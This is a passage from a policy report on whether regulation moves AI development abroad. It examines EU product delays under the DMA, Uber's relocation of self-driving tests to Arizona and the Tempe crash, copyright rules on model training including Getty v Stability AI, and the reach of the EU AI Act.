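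| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | September 2024 | Not licensed to EU companies | – | Mainly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | October 2024 | April 2025 | 5 months | DMA |
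| Apple's live translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | DMA |
| Siri AI on iPhone | Autumn 2026 | Spring 2027 at the earliest | About 6 months or more | DMA |

Four of the six products reached Europe after delays of three to eighteen months. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024, when Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. The version it eventually released there had fewer features than the American one. Meta also blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment for excluding Europe from the license for its Llama models, whose weights other companies can download and build on. It kept the exclusion for the next generation, released in April 2025.

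Apple blamed the DMA for all three of its delays. It announced the first in June 2024, citing "regulatory uncertainties", according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). AppleInsider reports that Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for writing, images and notifications, reached the EU in April 2025, but that Apple still withheld iPhone Mirroring, a non-AI feature that lets people use their phone from their Mac.

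The law was only part of the reason for the wait. Apple Intelligence worked only in English at first and gained French, German and other European languages at about the time it reached European iPhones, so most Europeans couldn't have used it in their own language much sooner. The same is partly true of Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI*, an article on the German site ifun, notes that the assistant gained French and Spanish in late October 2026 but still did not work in German anywhere.

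### Why development stayed where it was

The cause of Siri AI's delay in the EU is unusually easy to identify because Europeans can use it on Macs. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) confirms that Apple planned to release it in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. The DMA's access rules cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. Data protection law and the AI Act apply equally to Macs and phones, so neither can explain the difference.

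The case also shows how little the rule affects where companies develop AI. The assistant already worked, and Apple only had to decide which devices to offer it on. Moving engineers or the computers used for training wouldn't have changed Apple's obligations on iPhones in the EU. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, Google provides the AI behind the new Siri, so the company that withheld the product was not the frontier developer in this case.

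Withholding a product can reduce a developer's income and therefore what it can spend on research. But the loss lasts only as long as the delay, and it is the same wherever the developer trains its models.

### Were the delays bargaining?

Apple and the Commission disagree about who was responsible. Apple says that regulators' reading of the DMA would force it to give any AI assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including sending messages and making purchases, without enough protection against hijacking. Apple had designed an intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants safely use the same features as Siri. It proposed to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

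The Commission refused Apple's request for an exemption. In *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier says that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no rival assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Both sides can be right, because the DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI on the iPhone only if competitors get equal access, which Apple wasn't ready or willing to provide.

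Apple may well have been using the delay as leverage too. In September 2025 it asked the EU to repeal the DMA, and the Commission said it had no intention of doing so (Fortune, 2025). Apple made the request during the Commission's first review of the law and cited the features it had delayed as evidence of harm to users, according to RTÉ. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026), in the French edition of Tom's Guide, relays a Bloomberg report that Apple deliberately used the absence of Siri AI to pressure Brussels. Apple and the EU certainly negotiated over it. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed it with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on June 30, 2026, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks as Siri AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October the talks had stalled, according to Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026).

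Complying does take work, though. Apple said in a September 2025 statement (reproduced in MacTech, 2025) that it must make certain features work with other companies' products before it can offer them in the EU, and that this takes a lot of engineering. Live translation arrived three months later with the DMA still in force, which suggests that the delay was at least partly due to engineering and not only a threat. An assistant that can read private messages and spend money is also harder to open safely to other companies than a pair of headphones.

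The bargaining explanation is more convincing for Siri AI than for the earlier features. An 18-month head start would have been valuable to Apple even if it needed every month for engineering, and Apple publicly accused regulators of refusing "to engage constructively", which suggests it wanted voters to complain. But a company can bargain over a burden that is real. Apple withheld Siri AI only on the devices the DMA covers, which suggests that the law did affect the decision.

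A threat to withhold a product is more believable to lawmakers than a threat to leave, because withholding costs the company some sales in one market, is easy to reverse, and is something several companies have already done. Withholding products may also affect where smaller companies work. Apple says that app developers located in the EU cannot test or use the new Siri features on iPhones. Meta does not license its image-reading Llama models to any company whose principal place of business is in the EU, so a French startup that wanted to build on them could gain access by moving its headquarters to London.

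## Uber's self-driving cars move from California to Arizona

California's rules on testing self-driving cars are place-of-development rules, so a company can avoid them by testing in another state. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, and fifteen months later one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there. Uber's move is the clearest case of a rule causing a company to relocate the testing of an AI system. Federal investigators studied the crash closely enough that we can ask whether California's rules would have prevented it.

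### Sixteen cars leave San Francisco

Uber launched a pilot service with self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on December 14, 2016. Within hours, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened legal action because Uber lacked the permit the state had required for such tests since 2014. The permit cost $150, according to Fortune (2017), and 20 other companies already had one.

Uber argued that its cars were not "autonomous vehicles" because a person had to monitor them constantly. But California required a driver inside every test car at the time, so an exemption for cars with human monitors would have covered most of the cars companies were testing. Uber may have cared more about disclosure. Thanawala (2016), in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, points out that permit holders had to report every crash and every time a person took over from the system, and that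 these reports were public. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010. Uber did not have to release any crash information in Pittsburgh, where it had been testing since September.

On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars and invited the company to apply for a permit. Uber declined, and the next morning it sent cars to Arizona by truck. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, said in a statement, "California may not want you, but we do" (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). The same day, the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required no special permits or licensing.

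Given the timing, the cars almost certainly left that week because of California's decision, but it is less clear that the decision is why Uber tested in Arizona at all. In *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, Kokalitcheva (2016) asked whether Uber had already planned to test there, and a spokesman declined to comment. According to CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor*, emails that the governor's office later released show that Uber had started testing on Arizona's roads in August 2016, four months before the dispute.

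Uber moved only its testing, and its self-driving division kept its headquarters in Pittsburgh and an office in San Francisco. Uber accepted the California permit in March 2017, less than three months after leaving, and Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018) reports that it tested about 20 Volvos in the state over the following year. That is more than the 16 it had there before the dispute. Uber also kept expanding in Arizona, and by March 2018 it had 40 test cars in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix.

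### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

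The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
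| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators for that situation.

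The car did not brake even after the software detected the emergency. To avoid violent braking after false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not just soften the impact. By then it was too late to prevent the collision. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

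The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be somewhat optimistic. Uber solved the interference problem within nine months of the crash, partly by changing its radars' frequency.

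The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash.

Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's footage. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan.

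The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

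### Would California's permit have prevented it?

NTSB didn't find that California's rules would have prevented the crash, so the last of these findings doesn't show that a woman died because Uber avoided a rule. NTSB compared the rules of Arizona, California and Pennsylvania, and noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer.

California required companies testing with a driver on board to train their drivers, try out their cars in controlled conditions first, and report crashes and takeovers. It also required the driver to be either controlling the car or actively monitoring it. That requirement addresses the probable cause directly, but the operator in Tempe was already breaking Uber's ban on phones, and an Arizona law already prohibited drivers from watching video, so a third prohibition probably wouldn't have stopped her. NTSB's summary of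 California's conditions doesn't include a second operator, checks on camera footage, or keeping the car's factory automatic braking switched on, any of which might have saved the pedestrian's life.

Uber's own cars in San Francisco are better evidence. Uber was testing there with a permit when the crash happened, and the NTSB reports that all of Uber's 2017 Volvos used the same software as the car in Tempe. California had therefore already allowed the system that failed in Arizona onto its roads.

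The permit could still have helped in less direct ways. The DMV reviews applications and can ask for more documents, so an official might have asked how Uber supervised its operators. Public reports of takeovers might have embarrassed Uber into being more careful. But critics cited by NTSB argue that those reports can make testing more dangerous, because a company can lower its number of reported takeovers by letting the system keep driving in situations where a cautious company would have a person take over.

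If Arizona had turned Uber away in 2016, the company could have sent the 16 cars to Pittsburgh and tested them with about as little oversight. Pennsylvania had no guidance on testing when Uber was driving there before the crash.

California's permit therefore probably would not have prevented the crash. Moving to a place with weaker rules makes people less safe only if the old rule would have reduced the danger, and the permit requirement would have done little about the failures that contributed to the Tempe crash. The best counterargument is that Arizona's welcome may have led Uber to put more cars on the road than it otherwise would have. That would have raised the chance of a fatal crash even if each mile was no more dangerous than in California, but nobody has shown that Uber did more testing because of the move.

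A stricter rule might have worked. In July 2018 Pennsylvania published guidance strongly influenced by the Tempe crash. Under it, a company testing at more than 25 mph must put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone operator enhanced training. The guidance is voluntary, but by the time of the NTSB's report all six companies testing in the state had applied for a permit, and all used two operators.

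### After the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash, and a week later Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona. Uber then let its California permit expire. California's DMV said that any new application would have to address the investigations into the Arizona crash, according to The Business Journal (2018). California's rules did not apply in Tempe, but the state could still require Uber to address the crash before allowing it to test in California again.

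Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, with a state permit. The cars stayed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people on board and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Since 21 states still had no regulations on testing as of June 2019, Uber doesn't seem to have been simply looking for weak rules. *Uber resumes AV testing in San Francisco* (Carey, 2020) reports that California let Uber back in February 2020, initially with two cars that drove only in daylight. The crash seems to have made Uber much more cautious, though it's hard to separate its own choice from the pressure it faced from regulators, investigators and the public.

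Arizona did not tighten its rules. An executive order Ducey signed 17 days before the crash required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, but the state had no process for checking whether the statement was true. Companies with an operator on board did not have to submit anything. The NTSB noted in November 2019 that other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had, and it asked the state to require an application and have experts review it. The third link of the relocation argument, that the destination has weak rules and keeps them weak, was true of Arizona until at least then.

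The rest of the industry did not follow Uber out of California. The number of companies with permits grew from 20 in December 2016 to 50 by early 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, and NTSB counted 62 permits in January 2019. By comparison, only 16 developers had sent the federal government its voluntary safety report by late 2019. The growth in permits is strong evidence against an exodus, but it doesn't show how much each company drove, and it would probably have happened under any reasonable rules because the whole industry was expanding.

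California also had advantages that Arizona's lack of paperwork could not easily outweigh. Many of the companies' engineers already worked there. A company that hopes to sell rides in San Francisco or Los Angeles needs to show that its cars can handle those streets, and it needs a separate California permit to offer the service. That permit works like a place-of-sale rule. In April 2018 the state began allowing tests with nobody in the car, under stricter conditions that included constant remote monitoring.

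### Waymo's freeway pause

A California decision in November 2026 affected Waymo's operations in Arizona. On November 11 the California DMV barred the company from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a spokesman quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. It had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May.

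California's DMV ordered Waymo to halt freeway rides in California. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that, despite its headline, Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. The pause covered all five areas where Waymo offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Passengers in Phoenix lost their freeway rides after the California order, ten years after Arizona had advertised itself as a refuge from California's rules.

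Waymo could have kept or even expanded its freeway service in the other three areas. There are several plausible reasons it did not. A car that misjudges construction zones near San Francisco is likely to misjudge them in Phoenix too, and a serious crash there would have been very hard to defend a week after a regulator's warning. Waymo also needed the DMV's approval to return to California's freeways, which meant showing that it had fixed the problem. And the incidents may have worried Waymo enough to pause without any order, so we can't attribute the pause entirely to the DMV.

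The order had less effect outside California, where Waymo could resume freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami or Austin without asking the DMV. Its driverless cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, and it planned to keep testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

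## Copyright law and the place where models are trained

Uber had to put sixteen cars on trucks to get away from California's testing rules. An AI developer can avoid a country's copyright rules on training more easily, by renting computers in another country and leaving its staff where they are.

Copyright affects training because training requires copying. A developer downloads billions of web pages, books or images to train a model, and usually makes more copies while cleaning and reformatting them. Any of these copies can infringe copyright unless the owner has given permission or the law makes an exception. The law of the country where the copying takes place applies, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The copyright rules for training a model therefore depend on where it is developed.

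International treaties commit most countries to protecting the same kinds of work, but leave them some freedom over exceptions.

| Place | Can a company train a commercial model on publicly available works without a license? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Generally yes | The purpose must not be to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" in the work, and the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests |
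| Singapore | Yes | The company must have lawful access to the work |
| EU | Yes, unless the owner opts out | The company must have lawful access, and opt-outs for online works must be machine-readable |
| US | Disputed | Courts decide case by case whether the copying is "fair use", based on its purpose, the type of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market |
| UK | Generally no | The exceptions cover non-commercial research and some temporary copies |

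A developer that trains in the United States instead of the UK avoids a probable breach of copyright but risks a lawsuit, which it might win. The UK Government counted more than 70 American copyright cases about AI by March 2026, most of them involving fair use, and one court had already ruled against Anthropic's use of pirated books. Not every other country is loosening its rules. In October 2025, Australia ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, and that December an Indian government working paper proposed letting developers use any work they can lawfully access but requiring them to pay for it.

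Licensing all copyrighted training data would be expensive. Microsoft reportedly pays authors $2,500 for each book it trains on under a deal with the publisher HarperCollins, according to the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the economic effects of reform. At that price, a million books would cost $2.5 billion, or about 6% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year, and the developer would still have to negotiate over billions of web pages. So copyright gives developers a much stronger reason to train elsewhere than a safety law that costs them $100 million a year would.

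### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in the English High Court, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The copying did not necessarily happen in England, even though Stability is based there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explains in her judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), that Stable Diffusion came out of an agreement in which Stability gave two researchers from a German university group online access to Amazon's cloud computers.

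In June 2025, near the end of the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. The court therefore never decided whether training Stable Diffusion in the UK would have been illegal. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Smith wrote that Getty might still be able to sue in the country where Stability trained the model.

Getty's remaining copyright claim was about imports. UK law forbids businesses from knowingly importing an "infringing copy", which can include something made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This stops a company from pressing pirated DVDs in a country that allows it and then shipping them to Britain. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have required illegal copying.

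On November 4, 2025, Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that the import rules cover software as well as physical objects, and that a model can enter the UK as a download. But she held that an infringing copy still has to be a copy, and Stable Diffusion's weights did not store any of Getty's photographs, as Getty itself accepted. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. By the same logic, a history book is not an infringing copy of the library books its author illegally photocopied while researching it.

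The decision means that a developer can train a model abroad on works it could not legally copy in the UK, then offer the model to British users, provided the model doesn't contain the works. Some models might contain works they were trained on. In a German case against OpenAI, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorized them. Training abroad would protect a developer less if its model had memorized works in this way.

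Getty did win a very small part of the case. Some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images with Getty's watermarks, which infringed its trademarks. Where the model was trained made no difference to this claim, because it concerned images produced for users in Britain.

On December 16, 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She called the question novel and important and said the appeal had a real prospect of success (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty had until February 3, 2026, to file, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. In March 2026, the UK Government described the judgment as under appeal, and a law firm's case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, lists the appeal as pending.

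A win for Getty might restrict companies that publish their models' weights but have little effect on most frontier developers. As Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* points out, Smith found that people import the model when they download its weights, but did not extend this to people who use it through a website. Most leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their best models on their own or rented servers, so British users never download them.

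### OpenAI's submission and the UK's decision

OpenAI has linked copyright law to where companies train models. From December 2024 to February 2025, the UK government consulted on copyright and AI, and asked how it could encourage developers to train in the country. In its published response, *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI wrote that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models" based on clear regulation, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. It also credited American copyright exceptions such as fair use for its investment in the United States, where it had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project.

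This is weak evidence about what OpenAI would have done under a different law. OpenAI was lobbying for a broad exception letting developers train on copyrighted works without a license, so it had an incentive to exaggerate the effect of copyright. In the same answer, it also told the government that Britain needed competitive energy costs and a better planning system for data centers. And OpenAI committed to Stargate while American courts were still deciding whether fair use covers training, so it evidently did not need the legal certainty it was asking Britain for.

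OpenAI also warned that researchers would leave the UK, because talent gathers where companies train their models. But in 2023 OpenAI chose the UK for its first international office, partly to hire British researchers and engineers, even though UK copyright law was already relatively strict.

The UK government originally favored a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Only 3% of respondents supported it, while 81% wanted to require a license in all cases. Most responses came from creators and copyright owners, many of whom used template letters, so these percentages don't measure public opinion. But several AI developers also opposed the opt-out, because they expected so many owners to use it that too little material would remain for training. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred this option and would not change copyright law until it had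 better evidence.

The government also had to decide how to treat models trained abroad. The British Copyright Council, which represents copyright owners, had asked in its *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* for UK law to apply to any AI service offered in the UK, wherever it was trained. The law would then have depended on where a service was sold instead of where it was developed, which would have removed the advantage of training abroad. OpenAI objected that each country has the right to set its own copyright exceptions. It said that a developer training in Japan on a work with different owners in Japan and Britain would have to work out whether to pay the British owner for copying that Japanese law allows.

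The government left the law on imported models unchanged for now, mainly because developers might otherwise delay releasing their models in Britain or withdraw them. It cited Meta's decision to withhold a Llama model from the EU. Its main concern about a place-of-sale rule was therefore losing access to products, since Britain had no frontier training to lose.

### The EU's attempt to reach training abroad

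The EU has tried to apply its copyright rules to models trained abroad, which the UK declined to do. The EU's AI Act requires any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs. According to the Act's recitals, the introductory text that explains the purpose of its rules, this requirement applies wherever the company trained the model.

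Lawyers disagree about whether the EU can apply its copyright rules to training done outside the EU. Suppose a French newspaper opts out of AI training, but a developer copies its articles in a Texas data center and then sells the trained model in France. If American courts accept the copying as fair use, it was legal where it happened.

On the narrow reading, the developer has not violated the Act. The binding part of the Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't apply to copies made in Texas. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they cannot add duties to it.

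On the wide reading, the Act sets a condition for selling in Europe without changing American copyright law. Governments often set conditions on how foreign companies make imported products. The Act also includes a specific requirement on opt-outs, which would achieve very little if it covered only models trained in Europe, because developers train most leading models elsewhere.

The wide reading fits the purpose of the law better, while the narrow one fits its wording and the usual principle that a copyright law applies only within its own territory. Only the EU's courts can settle which reading is correct. Even on the wide reading, the duty is weaker than copyright itself, because the European Commission enforces the duty and the Act doesn't give the newspaper a right to damages for the copying in Texas.

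If the wide reading prevails, the rule could have a large Brussels effect. Apple could switch off a feature only on European iPhones, but a developer cannot easily remove one newspaper's influence from a finished model. OpenAI told the UK government that it is not currently possible to make a model "forget" what it learned from a particular piece of data. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a developer would usually have to respect European opt-outs everywhere or stay out of the EU.

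### Did copyright move any training?

The strongest evidence that copyright law affects where models are trained is that nobody seems to train frontier models in the UK. The UK Government knows of none being trained in British data centers, although Google DeepMind and others have staff in the country who develop them. Large AI companies told the government that they usually train in the United States. The think tank Onward argues in *Permission to Learn* that British copyright law pushes developers to train in places such as the United States, Japan and Singapore, and gives Stability AI as an example.

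But Onward does not show that Stability, or anyone else, moved training out of the UK. A company that has always trained abroad may be avoiding UK copyright law, or may be going where it can find enough chips and cheap electricity. If both reasons apply, relaxing the law would change nothing unless Britain also had the chips and electricity. The UK Government accepts that even a broad exception would lead to a British frontier model only if other barriers, such as energy costs, also fell.

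British companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. A change in copyright law is unlikely to be the cause, because the main relevant change, Britain's 2014 exception for non-commercial research, loosened the law. The existing law may have become a bigger obstacle as models came to need far more text and images, but they also came to need far more computing over the same period, which could also explain the decline.

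Copyright law could rule out the strictest countries as places to train frontier models, but it doesn't seem to determine which of the others a developer chooses. If it were the main consideration, Japan and Singapore should attract a lot of frontier training, since their laws are clearer than America's and more favorable to developers. Yet Japan, which has had its copyright exception since 2019, still played only a marginal role in large AI clusters in 2025. Most of the chips are in the United States, where the law is uncertain.

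Statistical studies do not settle whether copyright law affects where models are trained. The UK Government cites research finding that technology and hardware companies spend 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use. But those countries differ from others in many ways, and technology companies' general spending is weak evidence about frontier training. The government also cites a survey in which about a third of British AI startups were considering relocating. Over a quarter gave better funding or a larger market as a reason, and just over a tenth mentioned regulation, which covers far more than copyright.

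Better evidence would include a case of a frontier developer that trained in a country with strict copyright law and then left, or internal documents showing that a company compared sites and rejected one because of its copyright law. Developers rarely publish where they train their models or why they chose those locations. Court cases can force them to disclose some of this, but Getty's lawyers went through a full trial without being able to show that any training had happened in Britain.

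Copyright law probably discourages frontier training in the UK, but there is no good evidence that it has moved any elsewhere. It has also had little visible effect on where researchers work, since Google DeepMind kept its headquarters in London while training its models abroad. The UK Government notes that British startups which adapt existing models to specialized tasks are less able to train abroad, so the law may still constrain them even though frontier developers can avoid it by renting computers in other countries.

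A ruling by American courts that fair use does not cover training could provide a clearer test of whether copyright law affects where models are trained. Developers would then have a strong reason to move their training runs to Japan or Singapore, and little reason to move at that moment for power or chips. If they bought licenses and stayed instead, that would suggest that even an expensive rule is not enough to move frontier training away from the computers it needs.

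## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI directly, whereas copyright law affects AI training only as a side effect of protecting authors. The Act was one of the first laws to put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force that August. If strict AI rules drive development abroad, there should be some sign of it in the EU.

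### Whom the Act binds

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is roughly a company that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and offers it under its own name. The main duties on frontier developers therefore depend on where they offer their models, so OpenAI has the same obligations in San Francisco as it would in Paris.

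These duties depend even less on where a company is based than the GDPR's, which also apply when an EU company serves customers outside the EU. A Munich company that developed a model and sold it only in Brazil would not seem to be a provider under the AI Act, so moving to São Paulo would not free it from any of these duties.

Location does matter for organizations that only use AI systems in their work. The Act covers them only if they are based in the EU or someone uses the system's output there. A Dutch recruitment agency that screened applicants only for Canadian employers could escape the Act by moving to Canada, but this would not move any frontier development.

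The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out several other ways to avoid the Act. A model is on the market once a company offers it in the EU through an app, a website, a cloud service or a download. A company that pays a subcontractor in Texas to develop its model is still the provider. If a developer sells its model to an American customer, who builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer has the duties of a provider. The customer has those duties instead if the developer has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

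The reliable way for a developer to avoid the Act is to keep a model out of the EU, as Meta did with some of its Llama models, and the developer doesn't have to move any of its operations to do this.

### When development falls under the Act

Article 2 also exempts models used only for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The pre-market exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer could train the world's largest model in the EU, study it in the laboratory for a year and delete it without having any duties under the Act. The Act therefore gives developers no reason to move that kind of work elsewhere.

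For models that companies do release, some duties also cover training. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and hacking.

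The threshold is low by current standards. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 of these operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

With all the computing power it was using at the end of 2025, OpenAI would reach the Act's training-compute threshold in about four hours. Any frontier model will therefore probably far exceed it. The Act counts all the computation used to train a model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work between countries. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable despite its size, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

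Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Developers reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute in advance and, where necessary, to notify it before training ends. It also expects them to start assessing and reducing risks when the main training run begins.

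On the Commission's reading, a developer that releases a model in Europe has duties from the start of training. This fits awkwardly with the research exemption in Article 2, which excludes development before release. One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duties to any model the developer intends to sell in the EU, but that would leave out models a company keeps to itself. The guidelines narrow this gap by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only to help researchers build its successor would probably still fall outside the Act.

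Rules that apply where a model is sold generally don't cover risks that arise before release. This gap is the same wherever the developer works, so it gives developers no reason to relocate.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the rules for general-purpose models in place.

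| Rule | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025; Commission can enforce them from August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | August 2026; for marking by products already on the market, December 2, 2026 | Yes |
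| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as in hiring and education | December 2, 2027 | No |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | No |

The EU gave three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, member states had not set up the necessary authorities, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. It did not mention companies leaving Europe in the amendment's preamble. Most of the relief went to startups and ordinary businesses, while frontier developers must still meet the duties that apply to their models.

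The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Because the limit depends on worldwide revenue, moving the company's offices or computers would not reduce it.

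A company without European offices might still be harder to police. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, inspect companies that build products on their own models, but only at premises in the Union. The leading developers already do most of their work in the United States, so they have this advantage without moving.

### What companies said and did

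In May 2023, during negotiations over the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI did not yet have an office outside the United States, so "operating" in Europe meant offering ChatGPT there. If it had carried out the threat, Europeans would have lost a product, but no research would have moved. Altman was also trying to influence a draft, so the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done under the final law.

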